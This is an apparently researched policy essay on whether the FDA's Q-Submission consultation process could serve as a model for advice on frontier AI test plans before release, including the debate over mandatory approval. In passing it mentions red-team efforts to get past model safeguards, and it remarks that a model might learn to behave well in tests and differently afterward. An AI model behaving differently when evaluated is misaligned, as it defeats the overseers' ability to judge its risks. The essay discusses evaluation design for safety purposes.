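# The FDA's Q-Submission Program as a Model for Consultation Before Frontier AI Releases

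## How the FDA's Q-Submission program works

The Q-Submission program lets medical device makers ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) questions and get written advice before they apply to sell a device. Some people who work on AI policy want a similar program for frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability), so that developers could consult a regulator or an AI safety institute before a major release. Others think such consultation would achieve little unless the law also required approval, and still others think FDA-style oversight is wrong for AI.

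In the main part of the Q-Submission program, the FDA advises device companies on their test plans. The company then runs the tests itself, and permission to release the device comes later, through a separate application. Such advice differs from government testing of a finished AI model, which also does not amount to permission to release.

### Why a device maker asks first

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple items such as elastic bandages, most of which companies can sell without an application. Class II covers moderate-risk products, including much of the software that analyzes medical scans. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could do serious harm if they failed, such as replacement heart valves.

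A device's class largely determines its route to market. Most Class II devices that need an application go through premarket notification, or 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale, called the predicate. If a new kind of device with low or moderate risk has no predicate, its maker can file a De Novo request instead. Class III devices generally need premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route, which requires scientific evidence, usually from clinical studies, that the device is safe and effective. All three applications are marketing submissions. In a letter putting one application on hold, the FDA warned the company that selling the device without clearance would violate federal law. The company had 180 days to respond in full before the FDA would treat the application as withdrawn.

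A device maker that guesses wrong about the evidence the FDA wants therefore finds out late. By the time a hold letter arrives, the company has paid for laboratory tests and perhaps a clinical study, and may have to repeat some of that work. Early advice from the FDA is meant to prevent this.

### From 1995 to the current guidance

The program began in 1995 as a way to get comments only on investigational device exemption (IDE) applications, which cover clinical studies of devices not yet on the market. According to the FDA's *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2023), an earlier edition of the current guidance, these "pre-IDE" exchanges gradually expanded to include PMA, De Novo and 510(k) applications.

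Under the Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA), industry pays fees and the FDA accepts performance goals in return, through five-year agreements. In the 2012 agreement, the FDA committed to a structured process for the requests, which it now called Pre-Submissions. It issued draft guidance that July and the final version on February 18, 2014, which FDA staff presented in a webinar (FDA, 2014). The final guidance replaced a 1999 memo on pre-IDE exchanges and set up the broader Q-Submission program, which gives each request a tracking number containing a Q.

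The 2017 agreement changed how the two sides schedule meetings and added a goal for how quickly the FDA sends its feedback. The 2022 agreement refined those goals and committed the agency to explain when a phone call or email would do instead of a formal request. The FDA published a draft with that explanation in March 2024 and the final version, *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2025), on May 29, 2025. The guidance creates no enforceable rights and doesn't bind the FDA or the public. Its main deadlines come from the agency's commitments to the industry that pays it fees.

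### One Pre-Submission from start to finish

The Pre-Submission, or Pre-Sub, is the original and most common kind of Q-Submission, according to AdvaMed (2021), the device makers' trade association. To request one, a company sends the FDA a description of the device and its intended use, a summary of any earlier dealings with the agency, a note of which application it plans to file later, and, most importantly, a set of specific questions. The FDA has found it hard to address more than three or four substantial topics (such as an animal study or a statistical analysis plan) at once, and the most effective requests typically have no more than seven to ten questions. Part of the reason is that answers depend on one another. For example, comments on the intended use can change which performance tests make sense, so the FDA suggests settling the use before asking about the tests.

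The FDA also wants the company to propose something and ask for a reaction, as in "Is the animal model proposed appropriate based on the proposed intended use?" It discourages questions like "What should my clinical study design be?" because its staff do not have the resources to design studies for applicants. It also discourages asking whether a future application will succeed. The FDA estimates that preparing a Q-Submission takes 137 hours on average. The advice has been free, but the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*, a summary of the draft agreement for those years, includes a $2,000 fee for some initial Pre-Subs.

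Once the request arrives, staff have 15 days to check that it is complete. They look for a stated purpose, a description of the device, focused questions and an intention to file a later application. If something is missing, the FDA puts the request on hold, and the clock restarts from zero when the company supplies it. If the company has asked for a meeting, the acceptance notice either confirms one of its preferred dates or offers two other dates before day 75. If the two sides still have no date by day 30, an FDA manager contacts the company to set one by day 40.

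The FDA emails written feedback by day 70, and at least five days before any meeting. A company that finds the answers sufficient can then cancel the meeting. Otherwise, the two sides usually meet between day 70 and day 75, for an hour and most often by video. They discuss the written feedback and the original request. FDA staff will generally not comment on new material because they have not had time to review it. The company may bring outsiders, including health insurers, who can explain what evidence they would need before paying for the device.

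Nobody may record the meeting. The company drafts the minutes and submits them within 15 days, and the FDA aims to return any edits within 30 days. If the company objects to how the edited minutes describe a significant issue, the two sides hold a call. The FDA then finalizes the minutes and notes any remaining disagreement. The call covers only the accuracy of the minutes, so a company that disputes the advice itself has to send another request. The minutes and the written feedback form the official record, which the FDA asks the company to refer to in its later application.

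Other Q-Submissions serve narrower purposes. A company can use a Submission Issue Request to discuss its plan for answering a hold letter, an Informational Meeting to brief staff without expecting feedback, and a PMA Day 100 Meeting to discuss the progress of a pending application. In a Study Risk Determination, the FDA goes beyond advice and makes a final decision on whether a clinical study poses significant risk.

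### The terms of the exchange

The program is voluntary, and a company that receives feedback does not have to file an application. It may also depart from the advice, although the FDA expects any later application on the same topic to discuss why. The agency does not promise a favorable decision, and reviewers can raise new questions when they see the whole application. Silence on an issue does not imply approval, because staff generally address only what the company asked about.

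The FDA will comment on a plan to collect data, but it will not review the data before the marketing submission. As a small exception, a company with preliminary findings that are hard to interpret may ask a specific question about what they mean or how to address them in the application. This limit separates advice from permission. Without it, a Pre-Sub could become an unofficial first round of review.

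The FDA intends its feedback not to change, provided that the later application matches what the company described and no important new issue of safety or effectiveness has come up. Advice that the agency could drop at will would be of little use to a company about to spend money on a trial. New evidence of a risk or a significant alteration to the device or its intended use could justify a change in the feedback. Staff then have to acknowledge the change, document the reason and get support from management. If a company has not begun its study more than a year after receiving feedback on the design, the FDA recommends checking that the feedback still applies, because testing methods and clinical practice change.

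Subject to disclosure law, the FDA keeps the existence of a Q-Submission confidential, which protects companies that do not want rivals to learn of a product early. Minutes and other meeting materials are agency records, so anyone can request them under the Freedom of Information Act, and the FDA must release whatever the act does not exempt.

Perhaps the most important practical rule concerns timing. The FDA has found feedback most effective when a company asks for it before carrying out the planned tests. But questions about performance testing may be premature if engineers still expect to change the technology or the company has not settled the intended use.

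Pre-Subs are also useful for products that change after they go on sale, as software often does. Some changes to a device would normally require a new 510(k) or a supplement to its premarket approval. A 2022 law lets the FDA authorize a predetermined change control plan, which describes certain future changes. The company can then make those changes without a new application if it stays within the plan. The FDA highly recommends a Pre-Sub while the company is developing such a plan. The discussion does not authorize the plan, which the company still has to include in a marketing submission.

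### A language model goes through the process

The FDA keeps these exchanges confidential, so outsiders depend largely on companies to publish them. Innolitics' *Foundation Models (LLM, LAM, LVM, LxM) and FDA Clearance* (2024) reproduces the consultancy's request, the FDA's written answers and the meeting minutes. Innolitics sells regulatory advice and had a commercial reason to publish, but the answers are the FDA's own text and are not flattering to the applicant.

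Innolitics filed the request in 2023 for a device it called Contrast Llama. The software would examine a CT scan and report which part of the body it showed and whether the patient had received a contrast agent, a substance that makes blood vessels and tissues stand out. It relied on two existing programs that Innolitics had not trained. Llama 2, a large language model (LLM) from Meta, read the text labels in the scan file, while an image-analysis network measured organs in the scan. Innolitics planned to run both on local machines with frozen weights so the models would not change between testing and use.

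The test plan called for 200 random scans from four US institutions. One radiologist would label each scan and a second would review the labels. The software had to exceed 90% accuracy in every category. Innolitics asked whether the FDA agreed with the labeling protocol, performance targets, plan for controlling software versions, and choice of predicate.

The FDA endorsed none of the four. Its first concern was that Innolitics had not explained who would use the output or why. Clinicians usually already know whether a scan involved contrast, so FDA staff could not see what the device added. Without knowing how it would be used, they also could not judge how well it needed to perform.

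Where the agency had established methods to draw on, its criticism was concrete. It considered 200 scans too few for a product that was supposed to work with any make of scanner, and asked for results by site, scanner model and patient group. It also objected to accuracy as a measure, because accuracy depends on how common the condition is in the test set:

accuracy = (sensitivity × prevalence) + (specificity × (1 − prevalence))

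The FDA also asked for sensitivity, the share of contrast scans that the software correctly identifies, and specificity, the share of non-contrast scans that it correctly identifies. If 95% of the test scans had contrast, a program that answered "yes" every time would score 95% while getting every non-contrast scan wrong. The FDA rejected a margin of error of 100 Hounsfield units, which measure density on a CT scan, as too wide for software whose cut-off for detecting contrast was 200.

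The hour-long meeting cleared up the confusion about the software's purpose. Innolitics explained that the software would sit between other programs and filter out scans that the next program could not handle, and that no clinician would see its output. FDA staff then recommended a frozen model and said real data might be easier to use than synthetic data, which would require a great deal of information about the model that produced it.

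Staff left several questions unanswered. When the company asked how many scans would be enough, they replied that there was no "correct" number. Shrestha (2024), in *How to FDA Approve LLMs. Step 1 Presubmission*, an Innolitics article on the same exchange, warns companies that the FDA almost never gives a definitive answer on sample size. Staff also would not say whether the 510(k) route was appropriate, because they had not yet discussed the clarified purpose among themselves. They had seen few language model projects and, according to the minutes, did not really know what their expectations were. The company left with a clear list of gaps in its statistics and its description of the device, but without a standard for LLMs, because the agency did not yet have one.

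The follow-up request, published that October in Innolitics' *FDA Strategy for Foundation Models, Gen AI, LLMs, AI Scribes, and Beyond* (2024), had nine questions under four topics, about as many as the FDA recommends. The new version of the device classified scans from their text labels alone and used a newer Llama model. Innolitics departed from the FDA staff's suggestions in two ways. It would now run the main model on an outside company's cloud servers, and it proposed to repeat its tests every night to catch any unannounced change. It would also use synthetic cases for half of the 200 in the main test set, with a radiologist checking that they were realistic.

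Innolitics also asked whether an LLM could replace a human annotator, and whether the FDA had concerns about its predetermined change control plan. Under that plan, the company could rewrite the prompts or switch to newer underlying models, then rerun all the tests and confirm that the device still met its original targets. When Innolitics published the request, the FDA had not yet replied.

The agency has since gained some experience with such products. In December 2025 it granted 510(k) clearance to UpDoc, a device that uses an LLM for a narrow function under a clinician's supervision (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. One concerns what should happen when the developer of an underlying model, rather than the device maker, changes that model. Innolitics had raised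 much the same problem nearly two years earlier. The FDA's paper left it open, and is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

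## The case for voluntary consultation before a frontier AI release

The developer of a frontier model largely decides for itself which dangerous abilities to test for, how to test for them, and what result would make it hold the model back. The argument for consultation is that developers should discuss those choices with a public body before they run the tests, while the plan is still easy to change.

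The main benefit would be early agreement on what evidence counts. A developer that sets a danger threshold after seeing its results may be suspected of picking one the model could pass. And if government testers first object to a company's methods when the model is ready, the company has to delay the release or ignore the objection. In a consultation, the two sides would argue about the threshold before either knew the result. According to the UK parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company safety assessments differ. Consultation wouldn't either, but agreeing on the measure in advance should make such differences rarer.

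Consultation would also teach the public body about new technology. When Innolitics first asked the FDA about a language model, the agency's staff had little relevant experience. In its October 2024 request, the consultancy asked whether a second language model could grade the device's answers, with engineers and radiologists auditing the grader. Innolitics reports that the FDA asked the whole industry the same questions in a 2026 discussion paper. The FDA's staff had heard about the problem nearly two years before the agency asked the public about it, though this doesn't prove that the request prompted the paper.

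Finally, a public body can give advice without a new licensing law, and neither the US nor the British government currently wants one. President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier AI expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. In December the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Developers would have less reason to keep their models out of Britain if they were free to ignore the advice.

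No prominent proposal appears to name the Q-Submission program as a model for frontier AI, but there are broader calls for early engagement, including from the FDA. The agency recommends that drug developers who use AI contact it early to agree on how they will show that a model is credible, according to BioSpace's *FDA's New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement*. The FDA also encourages companies that want to use AI in drug manufacturing to approach its specialist teams before they file an application or start using the AI.

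### Four questions about a test plan

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on October 1. In May the model is still in training, but the company has drafted a plan for evaluating it. The company sends the plan to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models under voluntary agreements, or to its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Like a good Pre-Sub, the request proposes something specific and asks for a reaction. Its four questions, with invented figures, are:

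- We will compare people without biology training who use the model with similar people who use only a search engine. If the model doubles their success rate on a set of planning tasks, we will add safeguards. Is this threshold appropriate?
- We will treat the model as a serious cyber risk if it breaks into a simulated company network without human help at least once in ten attempts. Are ten attempts enough?
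- Two outside teams will each spend 300 hours trying to get past the model's safeguards. Is this a realistic test?
- After release, we will repeat the full evaluation only for updates that change the safeguards or raise the score on either risk test by more than five percentage points. Do you agree that other updates need no fresh review?

An adviser could find problems in this plan without seeing the model. A doubling from 1% to 2% means something very different from a doubling from 30% to 60%, so the biological threshold probably needs an absolute margin too. The cyber test has too few attempts. If the model succeeds on 10% of attempts, the chance that it fails all ten is

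0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so the test would miss the ability about a third of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 29 attempts.

Answering the question about safeguards depends more on experience. Staff who have broken through other companies' safeguards would know whether 300 hours is more than enough or far too little, and which methods the outside teams should try. They could also check that the plan measures what the model can do with its safeguards removed separately from how hard it is for a user to get past them, since the two are easy to confuse.

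Under the rule on updates, five updates that each added four points would raise the score by 20 points without triggering a review. The adviser might suggest comparing each update with the last version that had the full evaluation. A device maker might raise a similar question in a Pre-Sub on a predetermined change control plan. RAPS's *FDA updates Q-Sub guidance* notes that such plans still involve many unknowns, which companies can work through with the FDA before they get too far into development. The FDA can later authorize a device maker's plan, but the AI developer would receive only an opinion.

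The FDA's timeline would work for this release only if the company started early. Written feedback would arrive by day 70, and a meeting would follow by day 75. If the evaluation then took six weeks and the company kept two more to act on the results, it would have to send its questions by May 23, 131 days before release. If it waited until July 23, it would get the written feedback on release day.

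A 70-day consultation on the test plan could run while training continued, and would delay the release only if the company started late or had to change its plans substantially. The much shorter wait that some in the industry have pushed for applies to a later stage, when a model sits ready while the government examines it. A May draft of Trump's order allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners, and some industry officials wanted 14. The signed version allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

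A drawback of starting early is that the company can't be sure in May what the model will be able to do, and by August it may have discovered an ability that its plan does not cover. The FDA faces a milder version of this problem and warns companies against asking about performance tests while the technology is still changing. An AI institute could answer the questions about statistics early and allow a short follow-up once the model's abilities were clearer.

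Some advice would also be useful beyond one release. A Pre-Sub's feedback formally applies only to the device and facts in that request, but Innolitics' *FDA Pre-Subs* says that in practice reviewers are reasonably consistent when two products share a technology, intended use or testing approach. Similarly, advice on the number of attempts in a cyber test could apply to the developer's next model, although a threshold for biological risk might need to be reconsidered.

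Much of the Pre-Sub procedure would carry over with little change, including specific questions, written answers, agreed minutes and the freedom not to follow the advice. An institute could also promise, as the FDA does, not to change its advice without a good reason. The institute would need enough staff to answer on time, but CAISI and UK AISI have no equivalent of the FDA's industry fees and agreed deadlines.

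A frontier model also lacks a single intended use. The FDA could not judge how accurate Contrast Llama needed to be until it knew what the software was for. An AI institute would instead have to start from the harms it wanted to prevent and decide how much help toward each one was too much. There are also few settled methods for evaluating models. In an early post on third-party evaluations, AISI called the field a new and rapidly evolving science and declined to offer firm recommendations. Still, the FDA found serious gaps in Innolitics' plan without a standard for language models, and any statistician could spot the flaw in the ten-attempt test.

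The largest gap in the analogy is that an AI developer would not apply for approval after the consultation. A device maker follows the FDA's advice partly because the same agency will later decide whether to let it sell the device. An AI developer would still get better tests and perhaps a more credible claim to have tested properly.

### What governments offer now

Existing arrangements focus on testing models that developers have already built. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covering evaluations before and after release, as well as research. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that remained unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers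 often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can examine dangerous abilities thoroughly.

The agreements do have an advisory side. NIST expects them to lead to "voluntary product improvements," and evaluators from across government give feedback through a task force that CAISI convenes. But the announcement mentions no procedure for sending in a test plan and getting written comments on it. CAISI staff may well give such advice informally.

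NIST now lists CAISI as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center's duties include serving as the industry's main contact in the US government and helping to develop guidelines and best practices. It would be well suited to run a consultation service, which could address one company's plan in a way that guidelines for all developers cannot.

UK AISI also works mainly with models that already exist. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through evaluations before release. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes testing systems directly with developers and fixing flaws before wide use. This testing gives developers useful advice, but later than a review of their test plans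 would.

The institute has no legal power to demand a model, and in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it new models until the US had tested them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, citing Politico. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Consultation on plans might lead to fewer such disputes because the developer would not have to hand over a model. But a detailed plan could reveal what the company expected its model to do, and a government might object to sharing that too.

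The closest existing counterpart to a Pre-Sub is the voluntary framework that the June order, Executive Order 14409, calls for. Under that framework, described in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers could ask the government whether a model "under development" is a "covered frontier model," a designation based on its advanced cyber abilities. They could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They could also work with officials to choose those partners, who would use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

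The first part allows contact before a model is complete, but the developer asks for a classification rather than comments on a plan. In that respect it resembles the FDA's decisions on whether a clinical study poses significant risk. The benchmark for cyber abilities is classified information. Officials may share assessments with developers "as appropriate," but a company could have trouble designing its own tests around a threshold it cannot see. This process would address only one of the four questions in the hypothetical request, the one on cyber risk.

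The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. A White House official then confirmed that the cybersecurity tests were final but did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing that week. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies left out of the briefing would find it hard to decide whether to take part if the framework was not published. On September 9, a group of advocates urged Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

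The FDA keeps individual requests confidential but publishes the rules of the program, so any device maker can find out what to send and when to expect an answer. An AI consultation service could likewise keep classified thresholds and companies' plans secret while publishing its procedures, its deadlines and perhaps general lessons from its advice.

On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a separate White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. As Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord is voluntary. It mainly concerns how companies supervise themselves.

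Secrecy is harder to accept when few people can check the government's judgment. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. Liu argues that without an outside check, nobody with the right expertise can catch mistakes. The order has several departments help build the benchmark and requires the director to consult other officials, but the director makes the final determination.

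Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. The centers' agreements with the government restrict other work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, which the order does not supply. Liu acknowledges that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centers already have secure facilities and technical staff.

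The proposal would make the assessors independent of AI companies, but less clearly independent of the government, because the centers already work under Defense Department contracts and the NSA is part of that department. Consultation would create a related problem, because an institute that had endorsed a test plan might be slow to admit later that the plan had missed something. An outside assessor could be useful there too.

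### A shared file on the underlying model

The FDA has raised another way for frontier developers to work with a regulator voluntarily. Many new medical devices rely on a foundation model, a general-purpose AI system that another company built and may change. The device maker and the FDA often know little about how that model works. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the agency asked whether model developers could send it this information in a Foundation Model Device Master File.

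Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes a process in which a model's developer would send the FDA a confidential file. The file might cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results on health-related tests, safeguards and commitments about updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file in its own application, and FDA reviewers could consult it without showing it to the device maker. Companies that used the same model would not each have to submit the same information.

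The file would not clear the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective, and the FDA is considering whether to evaluate the finished device rather than the foundation model alone, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The agency took comments until October 19 and has not committed to the idea. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* also leaves open whether the agency already has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses.

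A similar file could support consultation on frontier models more generally. A developer could describe its model family, standard tests and update policy once, then refer to that record each time it asked CAISI or UK AISI about a new plan. A foundation model developer would have a commercial reason to submit the medical device file, because its customers need the FDA's permission to sell their devices. It would not have that reason to submit a general version.

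## The case for mandatory approval and the case against FDA-style oversight

Some supporters of stricter AI rules think voluntary consultation would copy the wrong part of the FDA's process. Because no marketing submission would come after the consultation, an AI developer that disliked the advice on its test plan could release the model anyway.

Critics of FDA-style oversight consider the power to withhold permission the most harmful thing AI regulators could borrow from the FDA. They argue that it would delay useful products and protect the largest companies, and that nobody can say what "safe" means for a system with countless uses.

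### Why companies listen to a regulator with a veto

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test a product before going further, then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. If a law required only tests, or only a report of the results, the company would still decide whether to release the product.

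The regulator usually wants more evidence than a company would gather by itself, so the company runs more tests and follows the regulator's preferred methods more closely. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable company will soon apply again, and a good reputation with the agency can raise its chance of approval and shorten the wait. Most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision, so companies have good reason to consult the agency before running them.

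AI developers also release one product after another, but a developer that ignored CAISI's advice on one model would not need CAISI's permission to release the next.

In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a US research group, calls control over market entry the FDA's "big stick." Fines in AI, by contrast, are often small enough for a large company to budget for. The institute takes no position on whether the US needs a new AI agency, but it credits the approval requirement with much of what scientists know about drugs, because companies had to pay for the research needed to enter the market.

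Early dialogue is part of that system. FDA staff and drug makers agree on a trial's end points, the outcomes that will show whether a drug works. The AI Now Institute thinks AI regulators could use the same method to fit the required evidence to each product.

### Proposals for an approval gate

In *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, cites Pre-Subs as a precedent for AI. Pre-Subs are voluntary consultations, but the institute proposes compulsory reporting to regulators before and during a model's training and before and after its release. Developers would have to give notice of large training runs and share information about them, whether or not they wanted advice.

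An approval gate would follow just before the model became widely available. The developer would have to convince the regulator that the model was safe by submitting the results of internal and outside audits, supervised small-scale trials, and red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A model meant for a critical use, such as running an energy system, would also need approval from that sector's regulator. Because standards for foundation models were lacking, the institute would start with lighter approval requirements and stronger transparency rules, then tighten the approval requirements as regulators learned more.

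*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) gives early conversations a larger role. Its design follows the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of new aircraft more closely than the FDA's approval of drugs. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee any model whose planned training would use more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). No model had passed that threshold at the time. While the model was still an idea, the developer and the regulator would informally discuss which features and abilities the developer could show to be safe. They could also start research on how to test anything new.

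The developer would then need permission to train. In its application, it would describe the model, the timetable and the safety and security measures, and predict how capable the model would be at set points in training. If the model exceeded those predictions, the developer would have to revise them and might have to strengthen its security. In extreme cases the regulator could pause the training.

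The regulator and the developer would write the test plan together. The regulator would lead on the list of requirements, and the developer on the experiments to show that the model met each one. Salvador seems to want the list to be about as exact as aviation rules. For instance, an aircraft's emergency lights must have enough power to stay at the required brightness for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs must meet extra conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them.

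In the hypothetical request to CAISI, the developer could keep its threshold for biological risk even if CAISI said the threshold was wrong. Under Salvador's plan, the regulator could insist on a different threshold and refuse to let the developer release a model that failed to meet it. The plan would also commit the regulator more firmly than a Pre-Sub commits the FDA, because by agreeing to the final list, the regulator would accept that a model meeting every item was ready for release.

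Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes moving toward mandatory approval in stages. Companies would first notify the government of a planned frontier training run. Later they would have to submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, including their plans for evaluating the model, and might receive feedback from independent assessors. This second stage closely resembles a consultation on a test plan, except that developers would have to take part. Eventually companies might need regulators' approval before starting the run, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments, and possibly again before releasing the finished model. Companies that refused oversight could lose access to the large numbers of advanced chips they need.

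### Why the drug model is hard to copy

Carpenter and Ezell ask what makes approval regulation workable in medicine and whether frontier AI has the same features. They don't judge whether such regulation has been good for medicine.

A drug is an identifiable molecule made by a known company. Thousands of patients take the same substance, so researchers can combine their results. Doctors know where to look for most of the harm. They have standard ways to measure liver damage, for example, and large trials can show how often a drug causes it. The FDA knows which trials are under way because a company must register a drug before testing it on people in the United States. Once the drug is on sale, doctors and insurers help keep unapproved competitors off the market.

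Even defining the product is hard with frontier AI, because a company can change a model's behavior by fine-tuning it (training it further, often on specialized data) or by connecting it to other software. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new model that needs approval, and whether evidence about one version applies to the next. The companies that deploy a model may also affect its risks while knowing much less about it than its developer does. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper left a similar question open for medical devices.

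The harms are also much less certain. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight described events that people can list but can't assign probabilities to. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may pose that problem and a deeper one, because some possible harms are hard even to imagine. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already thought of. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for instance, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Training might also teach an advanced model to behave well in tests and differently afterward.

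Finally, requiring approval before release might not contain the risks. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, but someone could steal the file that contains an unreleased model and use it. A regulator that acted only at release might be too late, so it might also need authority over training runs and data centers. Approval in one country would also do little about a dangerous model from a country with weaker rules.

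Carpenter and Ezell regard enforcement and the lack of established signs of catastrophic risk as the greatest obstacles, but they don't consider either permanent. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. The 1906 drug law let the federal government inspect and remove medicines already on sale, but not block new ones. Companies did not have to show that a drug was safe before selling it until 1938, or that it was effective until 1962. Those changes followed public disasters, but they also depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics.

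Carpenter and Ezell therefore recommend learning from lighter AI rules, such as registration and reporting, and from better tests. Different countries could try different approaches. They might compete to have the weakest rules, but the history of drug regulation is somewhat reassuring, because European regulators long asked for less evidence than the FDA and then moved toward the American standard. A more serious problem, which Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that a gradual approach could come too late if the worst harms are hard to recover from.

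Consultation, which they do not discuss, would be a fairly cheap experiment of this kind. After reviewing a few dozen test plans, an institute would know which thresholds developers proposed and where their methods tended to fail. Lawmakers could later turn the best practices into requirements. But the institute would learn less if the developers with the weakest plans stayed away.

### From "just like an FDA drug" to a voluntary order

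The White House took up the comparison with the FDA in spring 2026, amid worries that Anthropic's Mythos model could help hackers. On May 6, National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett said the administration was studying an order requiring new models to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug," according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

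The tech industry and others in the White House resisted the idea, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. About three weeks later, Trump canceled a draft order an hour before he was due to sign it, on the grounds that it might slow innovation. Even that draft was voluntary for developers, Tech Policy Press reported. Executive Order 14409, which he signed in June, was also voluntary. A commentator in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, wrote that the order "slams the door" on an FDA for AI.

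Trump's reason for canceling the draft was an old objection to the FDA model. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, called FDA-style proposals "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation." They feared that the United States would lose its lead in the digital economy. Carpenter and Ezell describe the libertarian position that existing tools, such as liability lawsuits and self-regulation, may be enough to deal with AI's harms.

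The critics' concern about competition has some support among proponents of FDA-style oversight. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that a multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, and that only large corporations can afford the FDA's most demanding processes. The AI Now Institute calls the agency a clear example of how regulatory hurdles hinder competition. Some of the largest AI companies have asked for licensing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators in 2023 that he favored creating an agency to license the most capable systems. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work only in an industry with few enough companies for a regulator to watch. If so, approval would partly depend on market concentration as well as contribute to it.

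The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the June order may have created an FDA for AI in practice. OpenAI delayed the release of ChatGPT-5.6 after the White House reportedly asked it to. Cato objects that no one knows what made such models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough.

The AI Now Institute, which generally favors stronger regulation, sees a similar problem with general-purpose models. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its harms for a particular disease, so it can accept side effects in a cancer treatment that it would reject in a headache pill. A general-purpose model has too many uses for a single judgment like this. The institute thinks FDA-style review would work better for specific applications, and that regulators of the underlying models could borrow from how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system.

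### How the two sides answer each other

Supporters of approval think good design could limit the delay and the burden on small companies. Under Salvador's plan, companies would do much of the paperwork during the months of training. Belfield expects only five to ten of the world's biggest companies to train frontier models, and thinks compliance would add little to their costs. A threshold based on computing power would exempt everyone else. This argument depends on frontier training staying expensive. Salvador warns that more efficient training methods could bring in more applicants than the regulator could handle, and that the process might be prohibitively burdensome for small companies.

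A regulator could set limits on particular dangers without certifying a model as safe for every use. The Just Security commentator argues that the June order's benchmark for cyber abilities already provides a basis for such limits, and proposes making review against that benchmark binding. Publishing more about the standard would also answer part of Cato's complaint, though a cyber threshold would not measure biological risks. Salvador concedes that very specific requirements could miss important dangers while giving an illusion of safety.

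Critics of approval can reply that developers have reasons to take official advice even without a licensing law. OpenAI's delay suggests that at least one company will change its plans at the government's request. But the White House has far more ways to pressure a company than a technical institute does. If developers followed an institute's advice only because they feared the White House, the consultation would hardly be voluntary, and Cato's objection to hidden standards would apply to it too.

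Lawsuits are a weaker substitute for approval than the libertarian argument implies. They usually come after the harm, and the AI Now Institute points out that it can be difficult to prove that an AI system caused it. The two can also be combined, and Carpenter and Ezell note that approval exists alongside liability and other controls in many industries.

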